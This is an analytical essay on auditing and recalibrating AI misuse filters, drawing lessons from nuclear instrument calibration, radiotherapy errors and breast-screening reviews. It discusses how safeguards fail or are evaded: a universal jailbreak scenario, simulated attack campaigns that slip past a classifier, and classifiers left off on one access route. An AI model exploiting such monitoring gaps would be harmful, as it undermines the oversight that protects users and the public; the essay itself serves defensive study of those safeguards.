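*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes such an argument for an imaginary AI assistant protected by trained refusals, input and output classifiers, and account bans. Hired attackers measure how long it takes to get around the safeguards, and a model converts this time into an estimate of risk. The developer releases the assistant only if the estimate is below a set threshold. The attackers keep testing after release, and the developer has to act within one month if the risk is forecast to rise above the threshold.

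Clymer and colleagues call the month an arbitrary stand-in, but they show how a developer could check whether it is short enough. They simulate the worst case, in which a jailbreak that works on every request suddenly appears. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because an attacker still needs a long time to turn the model's answers into large-scale harm. One month is therefore short enough. They say the argument wouldn't work for harms that someone could cause within days.

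Quarterly testing can be too slow in the same simulation. If the jailbreak appears just after a test, the developer may not find it for three months and may need another month to respond, which is one month more than the simulation allows. Clymer and colleagues recommend continuous evaluation in general, for instance by rewarding people who report jailbreaks. A developer who tests only periodically has to make more cautious assumptions about what happens between tests.

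Their claim that the safeguards will stay in place is weakly supported. It rests on the developer's own commitments and the judgement that no outsider is likely to be willing and able to remove the safeguards. But Anthropic had switched off the classifiers on the contractor platforms by mistake. The developer should also have to show, at regular intervals, that the filter runs on every route by which requests arrive.

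*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) discusses Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company's documentation for the model relies on an alert threshold for each ability, set below the dangerous level. If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular test won't reach the dangerous level either.

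The reviewers object that developers are actively trying to improve some of these abilities because they also make a product more useful. An argument that relies on a system lacking an ability can therefore become invalid through the company's ordinary work. They recommend that a safety case specify how long it is valid and why, and what observed behavior would invalidate it.

Such conditions matter more because outside review is slow. This one took six people about one day a week for three months. A filter that is updated every month would change about three times during a review that long. The company and its reviewers could agree in advance on which changes reopen the case, such as a new underlying model, a changed threshold or a new route for traffic. They could also agree to reopen it when test failures reach a set limit. In the example with 400 cells, the limit could be 13 new failures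 in one round. If failures were independent and still averaged 6 a quarter, 13 or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

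## How do other industries work out when a failure began?

A proof test can show that a device has failed, but the failure may have begun at any time since the last good test. Nuclear plants use calibration records to narrow down when it began, and apply fixed rules when the records are inconclusive. Radiotherapy clinics compare their machines with measurements made before the first patient was treated, and breast-screening programs review old images.

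### As-found and as-left readings

A nuclear reactor shuts down automatically when an instrument measures, for example, a dangerously high pressure. Every year or two, technicians apply a known, rising pressure to the instrument and record the point at which it triggers the shutdown. This first result, before any adjustment, is the as-found reading. They then adjust the instrument if necessary and test it again, which gives the as-left reading. Drift is the change between one visit and the next:

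drift = today's as-found reading − last as-left reading

The trade journal Quality Magazine recommends this comparison for adjustable instruments because it isolates the period between two calibrations. Someone who compared today's reading with the intended setting would count any error left behind at the last visit as drift. Suppose an instrument should trigger at 150 bar. Here are three invented histories:

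| Last as-left | Today's as-found | Drift | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 bar | 152 bar | +2 bar | The instrument has moved since the last visit |
| 152 bar | 152 bar | 0 | Technicians set it wrong last time, and it has stayed there |
| 152 bar | 150 bar | −2 bar | It was set wrong and has moved, by luck to the right value |

The first two instruments give the same reading today, and only the old as-left record shows which one drifted. The third would pass any check based only on today's value.

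Some drift is normal, so the technicians need a tolerance. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission discusses how to set one in *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021). In its example, an instrument may drift by 0.25% of its range in six months, according to its maker, but goes 24 months between calibrations. If it always drifts in the same direction, the drift over the four six-month periods adds up to 1%. If the drift in each period is independent of the others, some of it cancels out, and the usual estimate is √(4 × 0.25²), or 0.5%. On a range of 200 bar, the two estimates are 2 bar and 1 bar.

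The industry standard that the NRC endorses favors smaller tolerances for tests, so that wide ones don't mask a fault. It favors larger estimates of error for calculating how far below the dangerous pressure to set the shutdown. In the example, the plant would leave room for 2 bar of drift but investigate any drift over 1 bar.

The tolerance applies in both directions. TSTF, an industry task force on the operating rules of US nuclear plants, explains why the NRC's staff wanted this. Suppose a plant must declare the instrument out of action if it triggers above 153 bar, and cautiously sets it to 140. If that limit were the only test, the instrument could move up by 12 bar and still pass, although something would clearly be wrong with it. A shift towards triggering too early is also a sign of a fault, even though it does no immediate harm. If a shift exceeds the tolerance, plant staff must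 establish that the instrument is working properly before returning it to service.

Plants also use these records to decide how long they can wait between calibrations. Around 1990, better fuel allowed reactors to run for 24 months between refuelings instead of 18, and operators wanted to calibrate less often to match. The NRC's *Changes in Technical Specification Surveillance Intervals to Accommodate a 24-Month Fuel Cycle* (1991) asked them to show from as-found and as-left records that drift had rarely exceeded its limits. Because the rules let a plant run a test up to 25% late, operators also had to project the drift of each make and model over 30 months and compare the result with the drift assumed in their safety calculations.

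For a filter, the equivalent is to run a fixed test set immediately before and after every repair or adjustment. Suppose the miss rates are as follows:

| | As found | As left |
|---|---|---|
| Release | | 4% |
| March | 6% | 3% |
| September | 5% | |

An auditor with only the first and last figures would see a rise of 1 percentage point. The full record shows that the filter got worse by 2 points before March and another 2 after, and that the March adjustment hid most of this. Something is repeatedly damaging the filter, and another adjustment in September would not stop it.

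Filters differ from instruments in what causes them to drift. TSTF exempted purely digital parts from the as-found check because nobody expects their results to change between tests, apart from measurement error. A filter is also digital, so it has no steady rate of drift to project over the next 30 months. But this also makes the check more sensitive. If the score on a fixed test set changes by more than the usual variation between runs, somebody has probably changed a component, whether or not they logged it.

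The setting itself may also have been wrong from the start. When nuclear operators began formally calculating their setpoints, they found that some values in their calibration procedures conflicted with the results. Technicians could have followed such a procedure perfectly and found no drift. A filter's auditor should therefore compare the threshold in the running system with the one in the release documents before looking for more complicated causes.

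### Rules for an unknown starting date

Nuclear plants may run with certain components out of action for only a limited time, such as seven days, and must report it if they exceed the limit. So when a routine test reveals a fault, they have to decide how long it has existed. In its *Event Reporting Guidelines* (NUREG-1022), the NRC tells plants to assume that a fault found by an on-time test "occurred at the time of its discovery unless there is firm evidence" that it is older. Such evidence can come from the equipment's history or the cause of the failure. If the test was late, plants assume that the fault began when the test was due, again unless there is firm evidence for another date. A plant therefore can't make a fault look more recent by putting off the test.

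In one of the NRC's examples, a monthly test shows that a standby component doesn't work. Staff then discover that someone assembled it wrongly during maintenance 30 days earlier, and that the test after the maintenance could not have revealed the mistake. This is firm evidence that the component was out of action for all 30 days, so the plant has to report it. In another example, staff sample an air filter on day 1, and the laboratory reports on day 20 that the filter is bad. The fault counts as at least 20 days old because the sample date matters, not the result date. Likewise, if a reviewer reads a March log in June and finds that the safety filter missed something, the failure existed in March.

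The NRC has a different rule for estimating how much danger a fault caused. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025) starts from t, the time between the last successful operation and either the failed one or the discovery of the fault. The assumed duration depends on what the investigation found:

| Finding | Assumed duration, before adding repair time |
|---|---|
| The failure happened during the last successful test or use, for example through a mistake while staff were switching the device off | t |
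| The investigators don't know how the device failed | t |
| They know the mechanism, such as corrosion, but not when the failure began | t/2 |

Investigators can therefore use the half interval for an unknown starting date only after a thorough investigation has either ruled out a failure at the last operation or reasonably established the mechanism and cause. If they know neither the date nor the mechanism, they have to assume the whole interval.

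So when there is no evidence of when a fault began, the reporting rule treats it as new, while the risk handbook dates it to the last good test. The reporting rule is partly meant to spare plants from reporting every routine fault, but a risk estimate based on the same assumption would be close to zero for any fault found in a test.

An auditor who has to search old traffic for harm should search the whole interval between the last passed test and the first failed one. Suppose a filter passed a test on March 1 and failed the same test on September 1. If the failure was equally likely to begin on any day in between, a fair estimate is that it lasted three months, half the interval. But an auditor who searched only from June 1 would have an even chance of leaving out some of the affected traffic.

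The NRC also usually limits the duration to one year, even for a design fault that has existed since construction. Analysts mention any longer period in words but leave it out of the calculation. An audit of a filter shouldn't copy this limit, because a failure present at release may be several years old and the auditor needs to know its full duration.

A device can also become inadequate before it fails a test. The NRC describes a component that runs for four hours a month in tests and breaks down after 36 hours in total. In an emergency, it would need to run for 24. The NRC counts it as failed for the six months before the breakdown because it had less than 24 hours of running left, even though it kept passing its monthly tests. Similarly, a filter might pass a test made up of single questions long after an update had ruined its performance in long conversations. Its failure began with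 the update, when it could no longer do its job.

Filters call for different assumptions than pumps and valves do, and one difference helps the auditor. The NRC accepts a successful operation in real use as well as a successful test, and a busy filter has many successful operations. Only a block on a very similar harmful request would count, but if the logs show one on August 20, the interval shrinks from six months to twelve days.

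The other difference is that filters don't corrode, so the reasoning behind t/2 doesn't apply. If nobody changed a component between March and September, the NRC's reporting rule would also date the failure wrongly, to September, when it was already there in March. For a filter, it is safer to assume that a failure is at least as old as the last change to a component, unless there is firm evidence that it is newer.

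The NRC's advice on multiple faults also needs care when applied to AI filters. When several safety valves have similar faults in the same test, the NRC takes this as a sign that the faults may well have developed over time, since they are unlikely to have all appeared that day. Several filter failures found together may just as well be new, because a single update can make a filter fail on ten kinds of harm at once.

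If a device fails a test but works on every later attempt, and nobody can find the cause, the NRC's analysts still count the first result as a failure. They treat it as one the plant could have recovered from and assume it lasted for a period such as one test cycle. Auditors could treat a harmful request that gets through only occasionally in the same way, instead of dropping it because the filter blocked it on the second try.

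An audit report should state what the auditor assumes about when a failure began. For plants that process nuclear fuel, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects failure records to give the date of discovery, the actual or estimated date of the failure, and its duration. An audit report on a filter could include the same entries. If it gives only one date, readers may mistake the day someone noticed the failure for the day it began.

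### A machine that was stable but wrong

When a hospital buys a radiotherapy machine, its physicists first run acceptance tests to check that it performs as the maker promised. During commissioning, they measure the beam in detail and enter the results into the treatment-planning software. Guidance from the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) covers both stages and the later quality checks. Many of these later checks are constancy tests, which repeat some of the measurements and compare them with the original values. For a filter, the release test corresponds to the acceptance test, and rerunning it later corresponds to a constancy test.

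A constancy test can't reveal a mistake in the original values. Such a mistake harmed patients for years at the CoxHealth hospital in Springfield, Missouri. In 2004, the hospital began using a system for radiosurgery, which treats small targets such as brain tumors with narrow beams. The hospital explained that the chief physicist "chose the wrong measurement device" when collecting the calibration data, according to Health Imaging's *76 patients overradiated at Missouri hospital*. The New York Times' *The Radiation Boom* (2010) reports that the physicist didn't realize the small beam had to be calibrated differently. In February 2010, the hospital announced that 76 patients had received too much radiation, on average about 50% more than prescribed. It regarded differences of up to 10% as insignificant, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CoxHealth announces some BrainLAB stereotactic radiation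 therapy patients received increased radiation dose* (2010).

Such a mistake can happen when a detector is too wide for a narrow beam. The detector averages the bright center with the dim edges, so it reads too low. If it measures only two thirds of the true dose, the planning software will run the beam 1.5 times as long as necessary, and the patient will receive 50% too much radiation.

Repeating the measurement with the same detector would not expose the error. Let D₀ be the true dose rate at commissioning, D₁ the true dose rate today, and k the share of it that the detector measures. A constancy test then gives

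today's reading / original reading = kD₁ / kD₀ = D₁ / D₀

The error k cancels out. If the machine hasn't changed, the result is exactly 1, whether the detector measures the full dose or only two thirds of it.

The same can happen with a filter's grader. Suppose the filter lets through 100 of 1,000 harmful requests at release, but the grader counts only 20 of these as misses because it doesn't treat partial instructions as harmful. The company records a miss rate of 2% when the true rate is 10%. A year later, the same grader produces 2% again. The company correctly concludes that the filter hasn't got worse, but still doesn't know that it has missed 10% of harmful requests since release.

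Finding this requires an independent reference, such as a second grader who has not seen the first one's results. The auditor has to use the same reference on both the archived filter and the current one, or the change of grader will look like drift from 2% to 10%. Similarly, someone who measured the Springfield beam with the right detector and compared the result with the 2004 record could have wrongly concluded that the machine had become 50% stronger.

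An independent test can still miss a fault if it leaves out the part that is wrong. ASTRO, the American Society for Radiation Oncology, describes another clinic where the planning software calculated doses wrongly. An independent test of the whole treatment process missed the error because it used a phantom (a patient dummy) without the baseplate and accessories used with real patients. The error was discovered after a different physicist excluded these parts from a second calculation. The clinic estimated that this error alone had made the delivered dose differ from the planned one by about 15%. The audit that followed also dealt with a separate error in the calibration values entered during commissioning.

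Having an outside team test a filter with its own test items and graders is like the independent test with the phantom. If the company gives the team a special account with simpler routing, the team will miss any fault in the live route, as it would have missed the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

A faulty measuring device also casts doubt on everything else tested with it. When test equipment at a nuclear fuel plant fails calibration, the NRC's inspectors check whether the operator has considered the effect on the safety equipment it was used to test. A company that discovers a fault in its grader should likewise list every filter and version that the grader helped to approve.

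Radiation dose is a physical quantity, and hospitals can trace their detectors back to a national standard, so two physicists who disagree about a dose can find out who is right. There is no such standard for how harmful a text is. Two graders may agree because they share a blind spot, or disagree because the written policy is vague. An independent grader is therefore useful for revealing a problem with the baseline but can't prove that the baseline was correct.

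### Re-reading old images

Breast-screening programs have to work out when a failure began whenever a woman develops cancer between two screenings, which doctors call an interval cancer. Radiologists go back to the last screening image to find out whether the tumor was visible and missed, or appeared later. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* uses a common set of definitions to sort these cases. A cancer is a false negative if radiologists missed or misinterpreted it, and a true negative if it was not visible. Between these are minimal signs, which are visible in retrospect but too subtle to count as missed.

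*Impact of Risk Factors on Different Interval Cancer Subtypes* reports the results for 1,012 interval cancers from a program that had screened about 646,000 women. The radiologists classified 23% as missed, 17% as minimal signs and 48% as true interval cancers, which had not been visible. The other 11% were occult, meaning that they didn't show up on a mammogram even at diagnosis. The shares varied with the time since the last screening:

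| Time from screening to diagnosis | Missed | Minimal signs | True interval | Occult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 12 months | 28% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| 12 to 23 months | 22% | 17% | 51% | 10% |
| 24 months or more | 18% | 14% | 63% | 5% |

The sooner a cancer appeared after the screening, the more likely it was that the radiologists had missed it. But even among the cancers that appeared in the first year, they had clearly missed only 28%. So when someone finds a filter failure soon after a good test, the short delay is only weak evidence that the failure was already there during the test.

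The share counted as missed also depends on how the radiologists do the review. If they know that a woman later developed cancer, and where, they will look closely at that spot, and a faint shadow that nobody would have acted on may seem obvious. This hindsight bias makes the original readers look worse than they were.

The strictest remedy is to hide the outcome from the reviewers. The review *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes an Italian study in which three experts examined the earlier images of 130 interval cancers, mixed with images from healthy screenings. In 55% of the cancer cases, no expert would have recalled the woman for more tests, and these counted as true interval cancers. The 24% that one expert would have recalled counted as minimal signs, and the 22% that more than one would have recalled counted as missed. In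 a larger blind review in Wales, with 692 cancers and two readers, 17.7% counted as missed.

The Italian figures also depend heavily on the rule for combining opinions. With the same images and experts, the share of missed cancers would have been about 46% instead of 22% if a single expert's recall had been enough.

Other studies compromise by having radiologists look at the screening images before the later ones. *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* covers 110 negative screenings of women who received a cancer diagnosis before or at the next round. Five radiologists first read the images without knowing the outcome. In 53 cases, none of them saw anything suspicious, and these counted as true negatives without further discussion. The group then discussed the other 57 with the later images and biopsy results available, so hindsight could affect only those 57 verdicts. The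 study of artificial intelligence used a weaker precaution, in which the two radiologists looked at the screening image before the one from the diagnosis.

By contrast, the three radiologists in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* had access to the location of each cancer and the follow-up reports throughout. They counted only obvious findings as false negatives, which limits the bias somewhat, but hindsight also changes which findings seem obvious. Comparing the shares from different studies won't show how large the effect of hindsight is, because the women, equipment and definitions also differ. Measuring it would require radiologists to classify the same full set of images both with and without knowing the outcome.

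An auditor faces the same problem when people reread a filter's old logs or test results. If a reviewer knows that a user later did something harmful, that user's earlier questions will look like an obvious warning, and the reviewer may conclude that the filter was already failing at release. To prevent this, the auditor can mix the suspicious requests with ordinary ones that the filter also passed, and remove the dates and any mention of what happened later. Several reviewers should then judge each request separately under the policy in force at the time, and the auditor should decide in advance how to combine their verdicts.

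The ordinary requests also show how readily the reviewers flag anything. Suppose they flag 60 of 200 suspicious requests (30%) and 90 of 1,800 ordinary ones (5%). At the ordinary rate, they would have flagged about 10 of the 200 anyway, which leaves about 50 as evidence of overlooked harm. The same precautions are needed when a language model does the reading, because a prompt that reveals the outcome could influence its verdict too.

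A middle category is useful here too. If the old filter scored a request at 0.62 and the threshold was 0.65, the filter detected something, but not enough to act on. Such a request resembles a case with minimal signs, and the auditor can identify it from the logged score without asking anyone's opinion.

An auditor who has an archived release version can avoid some of the effect of hindsight by replaying the request on it. The old filter's output doesn't depend on what happened later, whereas a radiologist who knows the diagnosis can't reread the image as if for the first time. The replay doesn't show whether the filter should have blocked the request, so the auditor still needs people or a grader with no knowledge of the outcome to judge that.

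Old logs are also less complete than screening archives. Every woman with an interval cancer has an earlier image, and if it shows no sign of cancer, the tumor was probably absent or too small to see. A filter's early logs may contain no requests of the relevant kind for the auditor to re-read.

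## How should a filter be recalibrated without erasing the evidence?

To date a failure, an auditor needs the filter that failed, or at least its test results, and a hasty repair can destroy both. Recalibration means re-setting a filter's threshold or score scale, with or without retraining it. A company that finds a dangerous miss will want to do this at once. It can still preserve the evidence by working in this order:

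1. Save a runnable copy of the filter, and test it as found on a fixed set of harmful and harmless items.
2. Find the cause, by replaying the misses on the archived release version and checking the change log.
3. Make the adjustment that fits the cause.
4. Run the fixed set again on the adjusted filter, together with new items that nobody used to choose the adjustment.
5. Store the results as a new baseline record, and keep the old one.

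Nuclear regulators treat adjusting equipment before recording its as-found condition as a fault in itself. Under the NRC's *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk* (2026), inspectors check whether a plant adjusted equipment before a test in a way that made it pass. One violation in the NRC's *Maintenance* (1998) came from a procedure that had technicians adjust a hydrogen analyzer's gas flow before taking the as-found reading. The EU's AI Act has a related rule for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, after a serious incident the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

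### What is lost if the threshold comes first

Suppose a model update lowers a filter's scores, and three months later someone reports a miss. Here are invented test results for each stage:

| | Threshold | Harmless requests flagged | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 0.65 | 1% | 10% |
| After the update | 0.65 | 0.1% | 35% |
| After the repair | 0.50 | 1% | 12% |

If staff lower the threshold as soon as they get the report, nobody measures the middle row. A later auditor compares 10% with 12% and concludes that the filter has hardly changed. If 4,000 harmful requests arrived during the three months, about 1,400 got through, but the auditor would estimate no more than 480.

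In this example the auditor can still recover the 35% if someone recorded the old threshold. Moving the threshold doesn't change the scores, so the auditor can run the test set through the current filter and apply the old threshold of 0.65 to the scores. If the classifier has been retrained, its scores will have changed, and the auditor will need a saved copy of the old classifier.

Lowering the threshold can also hide a failure without fixing it. Suppose the filter never learned to recognize some kind of harmful request and scores the reported example at 0.30. A threshold of 0.28 would catch that example, but it would miss a similar one scored at 0.25 and probably block many harmless requests. If the request never reached the filter, as on Anthropic's contractor platforms, no threshold would help. If only the grader has changed, the company should leave the filter alone.

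### Re-setting the threshold on harmless prompts

A new threshold may be enough when an update has shifted the scores but kept their order. The company runs its stored harmless prompts through the updated model and sets the threshold at the score that only the intended share of them reaches. With 1,000 prompts and a target of 1%, this is the tenth-highest score. The probe doesn't change, and the company needs no new labels because it already knows these prompts are harmless.

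Shire and Kim tried this on the nine cases in the first phase of their experiment, where updates had raised the false-positive rate to as much as 15 times its target. The re-set brought the average rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target with stored prompts, and to between 0.96 and 1.02 times with fresh harmless prompts from the same source. When they replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, the re-set again brought the rate to within a factor of two of its target in all nine cases.

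These are averages over many random splits of the prompts, but a company resets its threshold only once. If the threshold is the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, the true false-positive rate has a 95% chance of lying between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With 10,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

To reset the filter's threshold, the company needs the stored harmless prompts themselves, because their old scores can't show how the new model will score them. The prompts must resemble the harmless traffic the filter sees now. If customers asked short questions at release and now send long documents, a threshold reset on the old questions will give the intended false-positive rate only for short questions. The company must also protect the stored prompts from tampering, because the new threshold depends on them.

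### The miss rate after a re-set

Resetting the threshold to a target false-positive rate uses only harmless prompts, so meeting the target doesn't show how many harmful requests the filter misses. Suppose harmless and harmful scores both follow normal distributions with the same spread. A 1% false-positive rate puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average harmless score. If the average harmful score is 3 standard deviations above the average harmless score, the filter misses about 25% of harmful requests. If an update narrows that gap to 2 standard deviations, the filter misses about 63%, even after the threshold is reset to give the same 1% false-positive rate.

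Shire and Kim found a milder version of this when Mistral-7B changed from a base model to a chat model. These are the probe's miss rates on two collections of prompts:

| | Before the update | After it, old threshold | After it, re-set threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 60% | 21% | 65% |
| WildGuardMix | 29% | 11% | 37% |

The old threshold caught more harmful prompts after the update because it was flagging far more prompts overall. Resetting the threshold removed the extra flags, including the correct ones, so the miss rate rose to slightly above its pre-update level. In the other seven cases, the miss rate after the reset was close to its pre-update level or below it.

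The company has to run labeled harmful items through the filter before and after recalibrating it. If the miss rate is too high at the intended false-positive rate, the company can accept more false positives or train a better probe.

A company without stored prompts might use recent traffic instead. It would measure the share of requests that scored above the old threshold before the update, then set the new threshold so that the same share scores above it afterwards. In Shire and Kim's tests, this worked well when 1% of the traffic was harmful in both samples. When the harmful share rose to 5% in the second sample, the false-positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target, and the probe caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts. The extra harmful prompts had high scores, so keeping the flagged share the same required a higher threshold. A wave of attacks during recalibration could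 therefore make a filter laxer, even though the share of requests it flags looks normal.

### Translating the activations back

Another repair, called realignment, changes the probe's input and leaves the probe and its threshold alone. The company runs the same unlabeled prompts through the old and new models and fits a mathematical map that estimates the old activation from each new one. The probe then runs on these estimates. Realignment requires a working copy of the old model or its stored activations.

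Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, update, layer and probe task. The update had damaged the ranking enough to need repair in 111 of them, and realignment repaired all 111. For probes that detect personal data, AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the ranking much worse, so the gain came from matching the two models.

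Duan counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70, and neither condition involves the threshold. Shire and Kim measured the false-positive rate after realignment in 27 cases. Nine came from each of the two phases, and nine were updates they had made themselves. A map fitted by ridge regression left the rate more than a factor of 1.5 from its target in all 27 cases, and a map restricted to rotations and reflections missed by that much in 13. AUROC held up in every case, but it had hardly fallen before realignment, so there was little ranking performance to restore.

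One likely reason for the difference is that the fit minimizes the average error over all prompts, while a 1% threshold depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores. A map can be accurate for most prompts and still move those few across the threshold. A company that realigns its activations should measure both error rates afterwards and may still have to set a new threshold.

### A repair loop that uses labels

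Sandoval and Topcu combine monitoring and repair in a method called Regime-Conditional Verification. It leaves an existing classifier in place and adds two small probes that read the classifier's activations. One probe is used for "safe" verdicts and the other for "unsafe" verdicts, and each estimates the chance that the verdict is wrong. If that chance exceeds one half, the system reverses the verdict.

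The two kinds of error need separate probes because the same clue can make one more likely and the other less likely. Mention of a weapon, for example, might make a "safe" verdict more likely to be wrong and an "unsafe" verdict less likely, but a single linear probe has to give that clue one weight. Separate probes agreed with the written policy more often than a shared one in all 60 comparisons. Across three classifiers and two datasets, the method caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items the classifier had missed. The false-positive rate fell in three of the six combinations and rose by up to 7 percentage points in the other three.

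The probes also provide an alarm that needs no labels. For each kind of verdict, the system counts the items that look doubtful and raises the alarm if the count stays above its usual level. Sandoval and Topcu tested this on Llama-Guard-3 with ten simulated attack campaigns, each made of one category of harm that they had left out of the probes' training. They steadily raised the campaign's share of traffic from zero to 30% over 19,000 items, and repeated this ten times per campaign. The alarm went off in all 100 runs, typically when the share had reached 11.5%. By then the system had processed about 7,300 items, about 420 of them from the campaign.

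In 90 runs without a campaign, the alarm went off 14 times. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would get about eight false alarms daily. A simpler monitor that compared the distribution of scores also detected all 100 campaigns, slightly later but with no false alarms. The probes' main advantage is that the company can retrain them during the repair that follows.

After an alarm, a grader labels 300 items from a mixture with the same share of campaign items as the traffic at that moment. The company retrains the probes on these items and tests them on 300 other labeled items. It accepts the new probes if the catch rate is at most 5 percentage points below its level before the campaign and the false-positive rate is at most 5 points above its own. Otherwise, the grader labels another 300 items for training, up to 1,200 in total. If the probes still fail, the company fine-tunes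 the classifier itself. This is the last resort because it changes the scores and can introduce new errors.

Within this budget, 79 of 100 episodes ended in an accepted repair, 64 of them on the first attempt. When Sandoval and Topcu extended the audit until they ran out of data, using up to 3,720 labels, the number rose to 87.

"Repaired" here means only that the system met the standard. The new probes had a higher catch rate than the old ones in only 44 of the 79 accepted repairs. The catch rate was unchanged in 27 and lower in 8, so the old probes would probably have passed in those 35 too. The tolerance for false positives is also wide. In one episode, the false-positive rate was 1.9% before the campaign and could have more than tripled and still been acceptable.

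The acceptance test is also small. In that episode, only 47 of the 300 test items were harmful, so each miss changed the result by 2.1 percentage points. Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned the classifier only in this episode, after repeated audits had failed. On a larger set of 2,820 items, retrained probes on the original classifier also passed, and they acknowledge that the fine-tuning may have been unnecessary.

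The researchers injected the drift themselves, one campaign at a time on a fixed schedule, and have not tested the method on drift that arises naturally. The campaigns newly exposed a weakness the filter already had, so an auditor can use the alarm to date the exposure but not the origin of the weakness.

The method preserves some of the evidence an auditor needs, because it tests the old probes on the same items as the new ones. But after each accepted repair, the new version's catch rate becomes the standard for the next version, so small losses can add up unnoticed, as they could at Sangfor's gate.

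The alarm's baseline for normal traffic also changes, because the company adds the campaign to its reference traffic after a repair. Sandoval and Topcu ran five sequences of campaigns this way. In the longest, which had four accepted repairs, campaign material made up 54% of the reference traffic by the end, and the next campaign raised no alarm. Another sequence ended the same way after three repairs. Labels were collected only after an alarm, so nobody could tell whether those last campaigns did any harm.

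Also comparing each repaired version of the filter with the original baseline would reveal a gradual decline in the catch rate. The NRC cites a similar rule for pumps in nuclear plants, under which staff record new reference values after a repair and compare them with the initial ones.

### When the company changes the rules too

Recalibration tries to bring a filter back to a target. If the company moves the target at the same time, the auditor has to separate the two changes. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, then moved the target in August 2026 with an update that cut diverted biology requests by about 85%. The new rules describe in detail which harmless uses are exempt, and the company asked internal and external experts to comment on them.

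Anthropic now lets questions about symptoms or laboratory results through on purpose, so they are not misses. The filter still diverts requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, which could serve research or weapons. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally responds to such content, but its announcement gives no miss rate. Readers therefore can't tell from the 85% figure whether the filter also became worse at catching what it should still block.

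To find out, the auditor can sort the test items by the rules that cover them. Suppose 300 test items should have triggered a filter under its old rules, and the new rules still cover 200 of them:

| | Items | Old filter lets through | New filter lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by both sets of rules | 200 | 6 | 14 |
| Covered only by the old rules | 100 | 4 | 90 |

Under the old rules, the miss rate seems to rise from 3% (10/300) to 35% (104/300). Most of that rise is intended. On the items that both sets of rules cover, the miss rate rises from 3% to 7%, and that increase may need repair. If the new rules had added any items, the auditor would list them separately too, since the old filter was never meant to catch them.

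The new baseline record should include both sets of rules and the date of the change. The 4 items in the bottom row that the old filter let through were misses under the old rules, even though the company now allows them. An auditor has to judge traffic from before the change by the rules in force at the time.

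## How far can the measurements be trusted?

A filter's measured miss rate can rise when the filter hasn't changed, or stay level while the filter gets worse. Two rounds of testing may be a year apart, and in that time the company may have replaced the grader or moved to other servers, and the testers may have become better at finding failures. An auditor can estimate the size of most of the errors these changes cause, and many of the remedies take little effort.

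### How many items a test needs

Suppose a filter's miss rate doubles from 1% to 2%. A test with 500 harmful items would find about 5 misses before the change and 10 after it, a difference that chance can easily produce.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives a convenient rule. The smallest change that a test will detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% level, is 2.8 standard errors. (This is 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, plus 0.84, which makes detection 80% likely.) If each round uses n new items and the miss rate goes from m₀ to m₁, the standard error of the difference is

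√[(m₀(1 − m₀) + m₁(1 − m₁)) / n]

Each round needs about 2,300 harmful items for the rise of one percentage point to equal 2.8 standard errors, because n = 2.8² × (0.0099 + 0.0196)/0.01².

| Rise in the miss rate | New items in each round | Same items for both versions, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 | 7,800 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 800 |
| 10% to 12% | 3,800 | 400 |
| 10% to 20% | 200 | 80 |

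The last column is lower because, as in McNemar's test, only the items on which the two versions disagree count. Let a be the share of items that only the current filter misses, and b the share that only the released one misses. Then

n ≈ 2.8² × (a + b)/(a − b)²

If the current filter misses everything the released one missed plus another 1% of items, the auditor needs about 800 items. If the current filter alone misses 1.5% of items and the released one alone misses 0.5%, the miss rate still rises by one point, but the auditor needs about 1,600. If the two versions' misses were unrelated, the auditor would need 2,300, the same as without pairing. So pairing saves the most work after a small update, and much less after the company installs a different classifier.

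These numbers apply to each kind of harm separately, so detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in any of ten kinds takes about 23,000 new items per round. Reworded items add less information than the same number of independent ones. Kaplan asked most questions in six wordings, and because the answers were correlated, the variance of a comparison was up to three times what independent items would have given. In the worst case, an auditor would need 2,400 reworded items to replace 800 independent ones.

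A report of "no significant change" should state how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan's test of harmful requests had 35 questions and could not reliably detect shifts smaller than 11 to 23 percentage points. If a filter's miss rate rose from 2% to 12%, a test with 35 new items per round would find no significant change more than half the time. These figures assume a single planned comparison. Repeated checks need a method such as testing by betting.

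### When the grader changes

In many tests, a grader reads what the user received and decides whether harmful material got through. The grader's sensitivity, se, is the share of real misses that it counts as misses. Its specificity, sp, is the share of correctly handled items that it counts as correct. If the true miss rate is m, then

apparent miss rate = m × se + (1 − m) × (1 − sp)

Suppose the true miss rate (m) is 2%, and the grader's sensitivity (se) is 95% and its specificity (sp) is 99%. The grader finds real misses in 1.9% of the items and wrongly reports misses in another 1.0%, so the apparent rate is 2.9%. If a new grader has a specificity of 97%, the false reports rise to 2.9% and the apparent rate to 4.8%, even though the filter hasn't changed. A drop in sensitivity from 95% to 75% would change the apparent rate much less, from 2.9% to 2.5%, because it affects only the 2% of items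 that are real misses, while a drop in specificity affects the other 98%.

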